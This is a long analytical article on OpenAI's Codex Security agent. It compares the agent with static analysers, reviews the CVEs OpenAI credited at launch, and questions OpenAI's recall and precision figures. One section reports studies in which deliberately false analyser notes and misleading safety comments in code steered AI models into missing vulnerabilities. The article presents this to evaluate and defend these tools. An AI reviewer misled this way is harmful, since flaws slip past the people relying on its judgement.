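One reason was that a static analysis report could narrow the agent's search. The report shows where another tool has looked, so the agent may spend too much of its effort in the same places. *vEcho* (2026) makes this criticism of research systems in which CodeQL supplies the suspected flaws and the model can only verify them. In IRIS, one such system, a model labels a project's functions as possible sources and sinks, CodeQL searches for paths between them, and the model reviews the results. Li and colleagues ran IRIS and Codex with the same model, GPT-5.4, on known flaws in Java projects, and gave Codex no fixed procedure to follow.

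| Type of flaw | Known cases | Codex found | IRIS found | CodeQL alone found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to files outside a permitted folder | 49 | 37 | 23 | 16 |
| Injected system commands | 11 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Attacker's script in another visitor's browser | 28 | 14 | 5 | 1 |
| Injected program code | 17 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 105 | 60 | 33 | 17 |

These results are for the general Codex agent, not Codex Security, and some of the published flaws may have been in the models' training data. All four types are source-to-sink problems, which static analysers are built to find, so the comparison cannot test OpenAI's claim about harder flaws. But it suggests the rules also missed most of the ordinary ones.

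IRIS narrows the search to an extreme degree, because its model reviews only what CodeQL passes on. An agent with a scanner's report could still search the whole repository. Some outside information even widens the search. When Li and colleagues gave Codex a complete list of each project's functions for reserving and releasing memory, it found 45 of 50 memory leaks instead of 34. The list, which was more complete than most real teams have, helped the agent recognise relevant code without marking any code as safe.

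OpenAI's second worry was that the agent would inherit assumptions from the report. A finding may assume that some input is trusted or that some check works, and the agent may start from that assumption instead of investigating it. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested a similar problem. They built an analyser that wrote notes about C and C++ functions, then asked models to judge vulnerable functions and their repaired versions. Some notes were deliberately false. For example, one described line 12 as checking a value, although that line contained no check.

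The model deepseek-chat recognised 75 per cent of the vulnerable functions when given true notes, but only 64 per cent when given false assurances about the same operations. In a follow-up, four of seven other models lost between 13 and 19 percentage points. False alarms instead raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on repaired functions from 67 to 79 per cent, apparently because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. It disputed 80 per cent of the false alarms but only 28 per cent of the false assurances.

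A scanner's report consists mostly of alarms, which these models did examine. OpenAI's worry therefore applies more to an analyser's reassurances, such as a note that a value has been cleaned. The absence of alarms about the rest of the code may also reassure, but Liu and Gao did not test this. They used no OpenAI models, and their models judged single functions without running anything. Liu and Gao found a partial remedy in a separate step that checked each note against the code and marked the ones the code contradicted. With this step, deepseek-chat's result under false assurances rose from 54 to 66 per cent on new functions. A second model gained 6 points, which could be chance.

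Comments in the code can mislead an agent in the same way. OpenAI said its model does not necessarily accept a comment that something is not a bug. Liu and Gao cite one study that used false safety claims in comments to get flaws past AI detectors, and another that found no significant effect on leading models in 100 samples.

OpenAI's last reason concerned evaluation. If the agent starts from another tool's findings, OpenAI can't easily tell what the agent discovered by itself, which makes the agent harder to improve. This matters much more to OpenAI than to a customer who just wants the flaws found. OpenAI could also run the agent with and without those findings and compare the results, though this would require extra scans.

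Separate searches help customers estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose a scanner finds 20 real flaws, the agent finds 30, and 15 are on both lists. The agent has found three quarters of the scanner's flaws. If those flaws are typical, the agent's 30 are about three quarters of the total, which would be 40. The true total is probably higher, because both tools find the easy flaws. If the agent had read the scanner's list first, the overlap could not be used to make this estimate.

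### The case for rules and hybrids

The strongest argument for static analysis is that its results are repeatable. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026) describes them as "rule-based, reproducible, and auditable". A bank that must show every release passed the same injection check can give an auditor the rule, the tool version and the output, and the auditor can repeat the test. Models need workarounds to approach this repeatability. *Beyond Static Guarantees* (2026) describes a detection agent that examines each sample five times and keeps only the flaws it reports in at least three runs.

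*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) notes that a static analyser also applies its rules to code that no test reaches, using few resources. It cautions that a superficial rewrite can remove a warning without fixing the flaw. Users know which rules ran, but not how many flaws those rules missed.

Agents can overlook code that a systematic search would find. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, both missed a memory leak in a file of more than 17,000 lines. Their text searches had not found `nlmsg_new`, the project's own function for reserving memory. The flaws the agents missed tended to be in larger files. File size made little difference to IRIS or to INFERROI, a tool for finding resources that a program never releases, because conventional analysis gives both tools a condensed map of the program. This is good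 evidence for hybrid tools, which combine rules with models, at least on large files. Overall, though, Codex found 39 of 50 resource leaks and INFERROI found 33.

Semgrep took less than a minute per project on average, with no model fees. Codex took about 15 minutes and cost $5.38 to search each project for only one class of flaw. CodeQL was slower than Codex, averaging 21 minutes. Semgrep's low cost makes it a strong choice for a team that wants to check every small change.

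Codex had a much lower false alarm rate than CodeQL. The study used Codex to judge both its own warnings and CodeQL's. Codex reported 44 suspected flaws across the 24 current projects and judged 35 of them real. It judged 86 per cent of the sampled CodeQL warnings false in the C and C++ projects, and 77 per cent in the Java ones. People rechecked 621 of the judgements and found 94 per cent correct.

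Some hybrids use a model only to remove false alarms. In *QASecClaw* (2026), Semgrep produces the warnings and a model reads the surrounding code to decide which to keep. Such a filter could dismiss a false alarm like the nightly summary, but it cannot find a flaw that Semgrep missed, and it may discard warnings about real flaws. When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to check the analyser's warnings one by one, it rejected 45 per cent of the true ones.

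Li and colleagues found that the model-based tools also caught most of the flaws that the static analysers caught. In their tests, a scanner's report would have given a good agent few new flaws. This supports OpenAI's decision not to start from static analysis reports, though teams still have good reasons to run a scanner as well.

### Sorting other tools' findings

OpenAI chose not to build Codex Security around static analysis reports, but by June 2026 the plugin could triage existing findings from scanners, bug reports and tickets. The changelog for version 0.1.9 lists this feature, along with SARIF export of the plugin's own findings.

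In the procedure described in OpenAI's *Triage a backlog*, the agent treats each finding as "an unproven claim" and reads the code without running it. It then confirms the finding, rules it out, or marks it for further review. If running the code could settle a doubtful case, the user can ask for validation as a separate step.

The instructions guard against some of the dangers OpenAI described in March. Tessl's published copy of *triage-finding* requires the agent to separate observed facts from "scanner prose" and not to dismiss a claim merely because evidence is missing. The agent must also check whether later decoding makes a value dangerous again, as happened in the redirect example.

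The triage feature is consistent with OpenAI's position in March. OpenAI had objected to using a scanner's list as the starting point for discovery, and the triage instructions forbid the agent to look for unrelated vulnerabilities, so a team that wants to find new ones has to start a scan. But in March OpenAI discussed scanner reports mainly as a source of bias, and by the summer it was offering to work through them, probably because so many customers had a backlog.

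OpenAI does let discovery start from one kind of lead, a published advisory about a known flaw. Tessl's *finding-discovery*, a copy of the instructions for that phase, requires the agent to pursue the lead until it has an answer, and finding a similar flaw nearby doesn't count as one. An advisory is usually better evidence than a scanner's warning, but it also directs the agent's attention. The instructions still call for a source and either a sink or a broken control, so OpenAI has kept the reasoning of static analysis but not its reports.

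In June, OpenAI also said that completed scans could feed into other tools through CodeQL queries. That would reverse the order of the usual hybrid. The agent would find a flaw once, and a rule that takes little compute to run would then check every later change for the same mistake. Writing rules that generalise is difficult. KNighter, a research tool in which a model writes rules for a conventional analyser from past repairs, found none of the 110 C and C++ flaws in the tests by Li and colleagues. A rule for the repository where the agent found the original flaw is easier to get right, since it can name that project's own functions.

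## The vulnerabilities OpenAI named at launch

OpenAI's launch post ends with a list of flaws that the agent found in open-source software. This list is the easiest part of the post for outsiders to check, because each flaw has a CVE number and the projects have published their own accounts of the flaws and fixes.

The list has 15 entries but 16 CVE numbers, since one entry covers two. Many entries give a function name or a technical description without naming the project, which has caused some confusion. In a guide to Codex Security, Vaughan (2026) attributed flaws in Thorium, a US government platform for analysing suspicious files, to a web browser of the same name.

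| CVE | Software | Flaw | Severity | Credit | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-32990 | GnuTLS | Writes past the end of a list | Low | David Aitel | 3.8.10, July 2025 |
| CVE-2025-32989 | GnuTLS | Reads past the end of stored data | Medium | OpenAI and OSS-Fuzz | 3.8.10, July 2025 |
| CVE-2025-32988 | GnuTLS | Releases the same memory twice | Low | OpenAI | 3.8.10, July 2025 |
| CVE-2025-64175 | Gogs | Accepts another user's recovery code | High | OpenAI | 0.13.4, advisory February 2026 |
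| CVE-2026-25242 | Gogs | Lets strangers upload files | Moderate | OpenAI | 0.14.1, advisory February 2026 |
| CVE-2026-24881 | GnuPG | Overflows on an oversized message key | High (8.1) | OpenAI | 2.5.17, 27 January 2026 |
| CVE-2026-24882 | GnuPG | Overflows in the security-chip helper | High (8.4) | OpenAI | 2.5.17, 27 January 2026 |
| CVE-2025-15467 | OpenSSL | Overflows on a crafted message | High | Aisle | 3.6.1 and others, 27 January 2026 |
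| CVE-2025-11187 | OpenSSL | Overflows on a crafted key file | Moderate | Aisle, Metadust | 3.6.1 and others, 27 January 2026 |
| CVE-2025-35430 | Thorium | Does not check file paths properly | Medium (5.0) | OpenAI | 1.1.2, August 2025 |
| CVE-2025-35431 | Thorium | Allows injection into user-directory queries | Medium (5.4) | OpenAI | 1.1.1, August 2025 |
| CVE-2025-35432 | Thorium | Sends unlimited verification emails | Medium (5.3) | OpenAI | 1.1.1, August 2025 |
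| CVE-2025-35433 | Thorium | Keeps old logins valid after a password reset | Medium (5.0) | OpenAI | 1.1.1, August 2025 |
| CVE-2025-35434 | Thorium | Does not verify its database server's identity | Medium (4.2) | OpenAI | 1.1.2, August 2025 |
| CVE-2025-35435 | Thorium | Crashes when dividing by zero | Medium (4.3) | OpenAI | Code change, 16 September 2025 |
| CVE-2025-35436 | Thorium | Crashes on a malformed email address | Medium (5.3) | OpenAI | Code change, 3 September 2025 |

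The projects rated the severity of their own flaws, except that GitHub rated the Gogs flaws and outside databases scored the GnuPG ones. The numbers are Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores, which go up to 10 and are based on fixed questions, such as whether an attacker needs an account. A score of 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is high, and 9.0 or above is critical.

OpenAI counted fourteen assigned CVEs "with dual reporting on two". The two shared reports are most likely in addition to the fourteen, which would explain the 16 CVE numbers. Fourteen of the flaws are publicly credited to OpenAI or a member of its staff. The other two are in OpenSSL, whose developers credit other companies.

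The dates fit this reading. When OpenAI announced Aardvark in October 2025, AIgazine's *OpenAI Launches GPT5 Agent Aardvark for Code Security* reported ten CVEs, which matches the three in GnuTLS and seven in Thorium that were public by then. Two in Gogs and two in GnuPG bring the total to fourteen.

### A memory error in GnuTLS

GnuTLS comes with certtool, a program that creates the certificates websites use to prove their identity. Someone who makes many certificates can keep the settings in a template file, and some of those settings are repeated pairs of text.

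Suppose the program reserves a row of 100 slots in memory for such a setting and stops reading when the row is full. C does not store the row's length, so programs often mark the end with an empty entry, called a null pointer. That leaves room for only 99 other entries. If the program reads 100, it puts the marker in a 101st slot that it never reserved, overwriting whatever was there. Programmers call this an off-by-one error because the row is one slot too short.

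The numbers in this example are invented, but the real flaw, CVE-2025-32990, had the same result. *gnutls 3.8.10 fixes 4 CVEs* (Coopersmith, 2025) reproduces the project's explanation that a template with a certain number of pairs for one keyword could make certtool write a null pointer past the boundary.

An attacker can't choose what the program writes there, so the most likely result is a crash. The attacker also has to get certtool to read a template they prepared, and people usually write their own. GnuTLS rated the flaw low for these or similar reasons, but OSV's *CVE-2025-32990* (2025) lists a high score of 8.2. That score is for an attack over a network that requires no account and no help from a user. Those conditions could apply to a website that runs certtool on strangers' templates, but they hardly apply to someone running it on their own computer. *CVE-2025-32990* (2025) from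 INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a score of 6.5.

A fuzzer with a memory checker could well have caught this flaw if it had run this part of certtool with a long enough list. OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects, found another of the three GnuTLS flaws, CVE-2025-32989. A false length in a certificate could make the library read beyond the stored data. Ubuntu's *USN-7635-1* (2025) warned that an attacker might use this second flaw to crash a program or obtain sensitive information.

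The third flaw was a double free. If the library hit an error while exporting certain certificates, it could give the same piece of memory back to the system twice. By the second time, the program may be using that memory for something else. Ubuntu thought an attacker might be able to run code this way, although GnuTLS rated the flaw's severity as low.

### A logic error in Gogs

Gogs is software for running a private site that stores code, much like GitHub. Users can turn on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity after the password, usually a code from a phone. They also get single-use recovery codes in case they lose the phone.

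When someone entered a recovery code, Gogs called a function to check it, passing the code and the identity of the user logging in. The function ignored the identity and searched the database for any unused recovery code that matched. A code from one account could therefore pass the check on another.

An attacker still needed the victim's password, but the second step is meant to protect people whose passwords have leaked, and the flaw removed that protection. The obvious fix is to accept a code only if it belongs to the person logging in.

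A conventional scanner would have had little reason to report this function. The function didn't crash, and it sent the recovery code to the database separately from the command, the same protection that fixes Juice Shop's login flaw. A rule that looks for ignored inputs would probably have skipped it, because the code names the ignored input `_`, Go's marker for a deliberately unused value. Recognizing the mistake requires knowing that a recovery code belongs to one person.

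The mistake dates from 5 April 2017, when the developers first added two-factor authentication. OpenAI's report, published in GitHub's *Gogs Vulnerable to 2FA Bypass via Recovery Code* (2026), describes the flaw as "Discovered via GPT5" in August 2025. The missing check had been in public code for eight years, which makes this the best argument on the list for an agent that reads code for its meaning. However, a scan limited to recent commits might have missed it.

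OpenAI sent the report on 6 August 2025, and the advisory appeared exactly six months later. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64175* (2026) gives the flaw a high score of 7.7 under CVSS version 4, and CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-64175*, from Croatia's national response team, gives it 8.8, also high, under version 3.1.

The second Gogs flaw was a missing permission check. Unless the site's owner had changed a default setting, anyone on the internet could upload files without logging in, and could fill the disk or use the server to distribute malware. OpenAI dated its report on this flaw 5 August 2025 too, according to GitHub's *Unauthenticated File Upload in Gogs* (2026). But version 0.13.4, which fixed the recovery-code flaw, still allowed the uploads.

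### Newer code in GnuPG

GnuPG encrypts and signs files and email. An encrypted message includes the key that unlocks its contents, wrapped so that only the recipient can open it. In the more serious of the two flaws, an oversized wrapped key could overflow the space reserved for it in gpg-agent, the background program that manages the user's private keys. The developers thought an attacker could very likely use this to run code on the recipient's computer, according to the advisory quoted in *GnuPG security release* (James, 2026).

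The oldest version of GnuPG with this flaw came out on 22 October 2025, and Gpg4win, a package for Windows users, first included the flaw in a finished release on 14 January 2026. OpenAI reported it four days later, and GnuPG released a fix on 27 January. Many users had probably not yet installed the affected versions, so this entry shows the benefit of early detection more clearly than most.

The other flaw was in a helper program for keys stored in a computer's security chip. To exploit it, an attacker needed a way to send commands to the helper on the same machine. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-5010* (2026) still gives it a severity score of 8.4, slightly above the 8.1 that INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24881* (2026) gives the message flaw. GnuPG's developers presented the message flaw as the main reason to update. That ranking makes more sense for most users, because anyone can send them an email.

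### Shared discoveries in OpenSSL

OpenSSL is another library for encrypted connections, but its two flaws were in how it handled messages and key files. CVE-2025-15467 concerns the Cryptographic Message Syntax, a format for encrypted and signed messages. OpenSSL copied a value from the message into a fixed-size buffer without checking the value's length. This happened before OpenSSL checked that the message was genuine, so an attacker needed no valid key. CVE-2025-11187 is a similar mistake with PKCS#12 files, which usually hold private keys. The OpenSSL project rated it moderate severity because people seldom open such files from strangers.

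The *OpenSSL Security Advisory* (Mraz, 2026) credits Stanislav Fort of Aisle, a security company, with reporting the message flaw on 14 December 2025. Fort had reported the key-file flaw on 11 September, and a researcher from another company, Metadust, reported it independently on 14 October. The advisory does not mention OpenAI.

These are almost certainly the two "dual" reports. OpenSSL credited Metadust, which reported a month after Aisle, so it acknowledged at least one later finder. OpenAI may have reported the flaws even later, or OpenSSL may have left OpenAI out for some other reason. There is no particular reason to doubt that OpenAI's agent found the two flaws, but the only public evidence is OpenAI's own statement, and one of them is the most dangerous flaw on the list.

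Aisle also used AI. Its autonomous analyser found all 12 flaws that OpenSSL repaired that day, according to *High-Severity Remote Code Execution Vulnerability Patched in OpenSSL* (Kovacs, 2026). OpenAI listed the two most serious, and OpenSSL rated the other ten low severity. OpenAI presented its list as examples of high-impact flaws, so it may also have found some of those ten and left them out.

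In February 2026, Jan Lübbe of the company Pengutronix reported that the message flaw also affected a second kind of encrypted message, which several earlier finders had missed. OpenSSL then revised its advisory, *Stack buffer overflow in CMS (Auth)EnvelopedData parsing* (2026).

Such overlap makes slow repairs riskier. OpenSSL released its fix for the key-file flaw 138 days after Aisle first reported it, and at least one other finder discovered the flaw in that time. An attacker with similar tools could have found it too. OpenSSH (2026), the project behind a widely used remote-login program, also observed in its August release notes that others often rediscover bugs found by AI tools.

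### Seven flaws in a new government tool

Thorium accounts for half of the fourteen CVEs credited to OpenAI. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, developed it with Sandia National Laboratories to run many file-analysis tools at scale, and released it to the public on 31 July 2025, according to CISA's *Thorium Platform Public Availability* (2025). The first fixes for OpenAI's findings came on 20 August, less than three weeks later. OpenAI's launch post includes Thorium among "widely used" projects, which is doubtful for software that had been public so briefly. Few outsiders had examined it by then, so its flaws were probably easier to find than those in GnuTLS.

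CISA (2025) scored all seven flaws between 4.2 and 5.4. The highest-scoring was an injection flaw that let a logged-in user change data in the directory of users and groups, including group membership. Another flaw was that Thorium kept accepting old login tokens after a password reset, so an attacker who was already in the account could stay in.

OpenAI called the file-path flaw an "arbitrary write", while CISA's summary refers to reading files. But CISA scored the flaw as harming only the integrity of data, not its secrecy, which fits OpenAI's description better.

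Thorium's flaws also affect how the full list compares with OpenAI's argument against starting from scanner reports. By a rough count, 12 of the 16 flaws are of types that fuzzers or common scanner rules target: seven memory errors, an injection, a file-path error, a disabled identity check and two mistakes that could crash Thorium.

The other four are the recovery codes, the open uploads, the surviving logins and the unlimited emails. To find these, a tool has to know what the software should allow. Existing tools had still missed most of the 12, or nobody had run those tools.

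### The word "critical"

OpenAI wrote in its launch post that it had reported "critical vulnerabilities" to these projects, but none of the 16 in the table is rated critical. Four are rated high, ten medium or moderate, and two low. In its own reports, OpenAI labelled both the Gogs recovery-code flaw and the gpg-agent flaw "High". The gpg-agent report is reproduced in GnuPG's *gpg-agent stack buffer overflow in pkdecrypt using KEM* (2026).

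Outside databases do rate two of the flaws as critical. BeyondMachines' *OpenSSL Patches 12 Vulnerabilities Including One Critical RCE* (2026) lists the OpenSSL message flaw at 9.8, which is understandable because the attack needs no key. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25242* (2026) lists the Gogs upload flaw at 9.8 under CVSS version 3 but only 6.9 under version 4. The lower score is more convincing because the flaw mainly let strangers misuse the server's storage.

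OpenAI may have used "critical" loosely, or may have been referring to flaws it didn't list. Readers who take the word as an official rating will overestimate the severity of most of the listed flaws.

None of the projects' advisories mentions a real attack. CISA had recorded no exploitation of the Gogs upload flaw as of 19 February 2026, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-25242* (2026). CISA noted public demonstrations of three of the seven Thorium flaws, but no active attacks on any of them.

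### Projects without a CVE on the list

The launch post also names OpenSSH, libssh, PHP and Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, but the list has no CVEs for them. Some fixes may still have been pending in March, which would be a good reason to withhold details.

The clearest later evidence is Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (September 2026), which credits "OpenAI Codex Security (amyb)" with CVE-2026-87639, a high-severity Chrome flaw in which the browser keeps using memory it has already released. OpenAI reported the flaw on 9 August, so it cannot be the Chromium finding from the launch post.

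libssh, a library for secure remote connections, published several security fixes in July amid what its developers called a "storm of AI-assisted reports". Nothing ties those fixes to OpenAI's March claim. For PHP, a programming language for websites, OpenAI gave no detail that would let an outsider match its report to a repair.

### The people behind the reports

OpenAI attributes every flaw on its list to Codex Security, but most of the advisories credit OpenAI Security Research, a team of people. GnuTLS credits the off-by-one error to David Aitel. Aitel is a veteran security researcher who joined OpenAI in 2024, according to Lawfare's *Dave Aitel*. OpenAI lists him as a contributor to Aardvark.

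The report therefore probably came from an early stage of the same project. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-32990 gnutls* (2025) dates its entry 15 April 2025, about four months before OpenAI released GPT-5, the model that powered Aardvark when it was announced. OpenAI has not said how much of the work Aitel did and how much the software did.

Even so, 13 of the 16 flaws have no other recorded finder, and the projects accepted and fixed them. This is solid evidence that OpenAI's researchers and their agent can find unknown vulnerabilities in real software, including some that is important and heavily studied.

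The agent's precision cannot be calculated from the list, because OpenAI did not publish how many suspected flaws the agent reported. The list would look the same whether the agent produced 20 findings, 16 of them real, or 400 findings, of which OpenAI's researchers discarded 384. Its precision would be 80 per cent in the first case and 4 per cent in the second.

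## What the published scan figures show

OpenAI has also published percentages and totals that cover far more code than the launch list, for Aardvark in October 2025 and for Codex Security in March and June 2026.

| Date | Figure | What OpenAI counted | Code | Who or what confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 92% | Known and planted vulnerabilities that Aardvark found | "Golden" test repositories | A list of flaws known in advance |
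| October 2025 | 1.2% | Commits that introduce bugs of any kind | Not stated | Not stated |
| March 2026 | 792 critical, 10,561 high | Findings from over 1.2 million commits in 30 days | Beta customers' repositories | No published check by people |
| March 2026 | 84% less | "Noise", which OpenAI did not define | One case | Not stated |
| March 2026 | Over 90% less | Rate of findings with exaggerated severity | Not stated | Not stated |
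| March 2026 | Over 50% less | False positive rates | "All repositories" | Not stated |
| June 2026 | Over 70,000 | Findings marked as fixed | Over 30,000 codebases | People reviewing the findings |
| June 2026 | Over 500,000 | Findings judged to be fixed | The same codebases | An automatic check |

OpenAI has not released the data behind these figures, so outsiders cannot recalculate them. Other researchers have since run their own tests, including two on Codex Security itself.

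### Recall on known flaws

The 92 per cent figure is recall, the share of known vulnerabilities that Aardvark found. OpenAI ran it on repositories with known vulnerabilities, including some planted for the test. Recall is hard to measure any other way, because nobody can count the missed flaws in ordinary code.

The announcement does not give the number of flaws, so the uncertainty in the 92 per cent recall figure cannot be calculated. If the tool found 23 of 25 flaws, its true recall could be anywhere from about 75 to 98 per cent. If it found 460 of 500, the range would be about 89 to 94 per cent. Some of the known flaws may also have been in the model's training data. Recall does not account for false alarms, so a tool that reported every line of code as vulnerable would have perfect recall, and OpenAI gave no precision figure for the same test.

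OpenAI also did not say what Aardvark had to report to get credit for a flaw. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (Tal, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the rule for giving credit can change the result greatly. The researchers tested Codex Security on 20 open-source web applications with 108 vulnerabilities. Some of the flaws came with applications that are vulnerable on purpose, and the researchers planted the rest with the help of AI models. They confirmed each flaw with a working attack, then ran one standard scan of each application with each of three GPT-5.6 models (Luna, Terra and Sol).

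Under the researchers' main rule, a finding had to name the right type of flaw and locate it to within two lines. For most flaws, that meant locating both the source and the sink. Codex Security with Sol, the most expensive of the three models, found 34 of the 108 flaws by this rule. The researchers also rescored the same reports under other rules.

| What counts as finding a flaw | Flaws found with Sol | Recall |
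|---|---|---|
| Right type, exact line | 2 | 2% |
| Right type, within 2 lines | 34 | 31% |
| Right type, within 10 lines | 71 | 66% |
| Right type, right file | 80 | 74% |
| Right type, anywhere in the application | 88 | 81% |

Codex Security often reported the top of a function instead of the dangerous line inside it. In an application called Conduit, for example, a function passes an unsanitized file name into a system command. The agent reported the line where the function begins, six lines above the dangerous call.

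Tal and colleagues argue that developers need the exact line to act on a finding. Software that attaches warnings to particular lines does need it, but a person who opened the Conduit function would see the problem at once. The results for ten lines or the right file probably better reflect how useful the agent is to a human reviewer, although they may include a few lucky matches.

Which model finds more flaws also depends on the rule. Under the two-line rule, Luna found 45 and Sol 34. With a ten-line margin, Sol found 71 and Luna 61. Scanning all 20 applications cost about $745 with Sol and $21 with Luna, so Luna may still be better value.

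All the researchers work for Snyk, a security company whose static analyser, Snyk Code, came first with 89 flaws under the main rule. Claude Code's security review, using Anthropic's Opus 5 model, found 85. Both stayed ahead of Codex Security under all 20 alternative rules the researchers tried. Some of the instructions for planting flaws included examples from a Snyk database, which may have helped Snyk Code. The GPT-5.6 models may also have had an advantage, because they helped plant flaws that they later had to find.

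Even the most generous rule gives a recall 11 points below OpenAI's 92 per cent. The two tests used different code, models and scoring, so the gap is not evidence that the agent has got worse. Buyers still have reason to be wary of expecting 92 per cent on their own code.

### Recall on real code changes

Planted flaws may differ from programmers' accidental mistakes. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, instead collected 265 past changes to nine large projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. Nearly all had introduced a real vulnerability, and a few were attempted repairs that left one in place. The agents had to review each change as if it were new.

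To check that a change had caused a flaw, the researchers usually ran the same attack on the code before the change, after it, and after the later repair. The attack had to succeed on the middle version and fail on the other two. Automatic checks like this settled 217 cases, and people decided the other 48. Another AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, then judged whether an agent's report explained the actual cause of the flaw, and gave no credit for a vague warning about the right line.

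Codex Security, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, found 126 of the 265 flaws, or 47.5 per cent. The same model in ordinary Codex found 148, or 55.8 per cent, at about a fifth of the cost. Codex Security found nine flaws that ordinary Codex missed, but missed 31 that ordinary Codex found. In 21 of those 31 cases, it reported nothing.

This result is awkward for a specialised product, but the test left out much of what distinguishes Codex Security. Yang and colleagues used its narrow scan for code changes, turned off network access and the use of multiple agents, and forbade long builds and tests. The agent could therefore do little to confirm suspected vulnerabilities by running code. An agent designed to avoid false alarms may reasonably leave out vulnerabilities it cannot confirm. The study did not measure precision, so we don't know whether reporting less spared reviewers many false alarms.

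A harness can also raise recall. Anthropic's Defending Code, a published example of a security harness, found 81.5 per cent of the flaws in the 260 cases it completed, compared with 73.8 per cent for the same Claude model without it. It cost about ten times as much and produced more than three times as many findings.

Changing the model made a bigger difference than changing the harness. GPT-6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, found 76.2 per cent of the flaws when run in ordinary Codex, about 20 percentage points more than GPT-5.6 Sol. The results for Codex Security may therefore already be out of date for customers whose scans use a newer model.

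Codex Security found 61 per cent of the memory errors but only 34 per cent of the logic errors. OpenAI's case for an agent rests partly on its ability to catch logic errors, which conventional tools tend to miss. The agent may still catch more of them than those tools do, but this study did not test that. About a third of the logic errors were in V8, Google Chrome's JavaScript engine, where every kind of flaw was harder to find.

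### Findings in customers' code

In March, OpenAI reported that Codex Security had scanned more than 1.2 million commits over the previous 30 days and produced 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. If each finding belongs to a different commit, 0.07 per cent of commits had a critical finding and 0.88 per cent had a high-severity one. OpenAI cited the low critical rate as evidence that the agent can find security problems in large volumes of code "while minimizing noise to reviewers".

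A low rate of critical findings is not evidence that few of them were false, since the rate would be the same if all 792 were false. A low rate could also mean that the agent missed most of the critical flaws. To judge the noise, readers would need to know how many findings customers investigated and how many of those were real.

The March totals also fit poorly with OpenAI's earlier estimate that 1.2 per cent of commits introduce bugs. At that rate, 1.2 million commits would introduce about 14,400 bugs of all kinds, most of which probably would not affect security. Yet the agent reported 11,353 high or critical vulnerabilities, 79 per cent of that number. The customers' code may have been unusually buggy, or the agent may have found old flaws while examining new commits. It may also have reported some flaws several times, overstated their severity, or reported false positives. OpenAI has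 not published enough data to distinguish between these explanations.

The 11,353 findings came from the repositories of beta customers. OpenAI described its work on open-source software separately, further down the same post. Some news reports misunderstood this. The Hacker News (2026) wrote that the findings included vulnerabilities in OpenSSH, GnuTLS, Chromium and other open-source projects, and ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Launches Codex Security, Scanning 1.2 Million Code Commits* (2026) also placed them in major open-source projects. The findings also can't include the 16 flaws on the launch list, because the affected projects knew about all of them by the end of January, before the 30-day period began.

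Axios made two other mistakes. It reported nearly 800 critical findings "including" more than 10,500 high-severity ones, which is impossible. It also described the repositories as "external-facing", but OpenAI had called them external because they belonged to customers, and their software was not necessarily open to the internet.

### What a halved false positive rate means

OpenAI also said in March that false positive rates had fallen by more than 50 per cent during the beta. It did not give the starting rate, so customers cannot work out how many false alarms to expect.

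Suppose a team makes 1,000 commits, 10 of which contain a vulnerability, and a scanner finds 92 per cent of the vulnerable ones. On average it catches 9.2 of them. If it also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the 990 harmless commits, it raises 19.8 false alarms. Its precision is then

9.2 / (9.2 + 19.8) = 32%

Halving the false alarm rate to 1 per cent leaves 9.9 false alarms and raises precision to 48 per cent, so the team would still review slightly more false alarms than real flaws. Other starting values give very different results.

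| Harmless commits flagged, before and after | False alarms, before and after | Precision, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10% → 5% | 99 → 49.5 | 9% → 16% |
| 2% → 1% | 19.8 → 9.9 | 32% → 48% |
| 0.2% → 0.1% | 2 → 1 | 82% → 90% |

The false alarm rate has to be very low because harmless commits outnumber vulnerable ones by 99 to 1 in this example.

OpenAI's phrase "false positive rates on detections" could instead mean the share of findings that are false. Precision would then be the remaining share, so a fall in false findings from 80 to 40 per cent would raise precision from 20 to 60 per cent, while a fall from 10 to 5 per cent would raise it only from 90 to 95 per cent.

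A scanner can also reduce false alarms by reporting less. Suppose the false alarm rate in the example falls from 2 to 1 per cent, but recall also falls, from 92 to 60 per cent. Precision still improves from 32 to 38 per cent, but the number of vulnerable commits the scanner misses rises from about one to four. OpenAI did not publish a new recall figure in March, so customers cannot check whether recall fell along with false alarms.

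The other two improvements have the same problem. An 84 per cent cut in noise could mean 16 useless findings instead of 100, or 160 instead of 1,000. OpenAI reported this cut for a single case, probably one of its best. It also did not say how common exaggerated severity ratings had been before they fell by more than 90 per cent, or who decided that they were exaggerated, though the reduction may well have saved reviewers a lot of time.

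### Outside evidence on precision

The Snyk test gives a rough lower limit for the precision of Codex Security. With Sol, the agent reported 267 findings, of which 34 (13 per cent) matched a listed flaw under the two-line rule and 80 (30 per cent) under the right-file rule. The true precision is almost certainly higher, because the researchers' list covered only 14 types of vulnerability and left out some real flaws.

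Tal and colleagues showed this by examining 15 suspected flaws that several AI configurations had reported but that were missing from both the list and Snyk Code's results. AI agents reviewed the code first, then one of the researchers decided whether each flaw was real. Thirteen were. The researchers singled out seven as entirely new and within the tested types, and reproduced attacks on all seven in the running applications. Between them, the three Codex Security configurations had reported all seven. But the researchers examined only suspected flaws that several configurations had reported, which are more likely to be real than an average finding.

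Other tests measured ordinary Codex, which has no special instructions for security work. *Benchmarking Endor Labs AI SAST* (Johnson and Durieux, 2026) reports that Codex had a precision of 86 per cent on eight open-source projects. Johnson and Durieux work with Endor Labs, which sells a competing scanner. The company's security researchers combined the real flaws found by all the tools, added others from their own review, and verified each one by hand.

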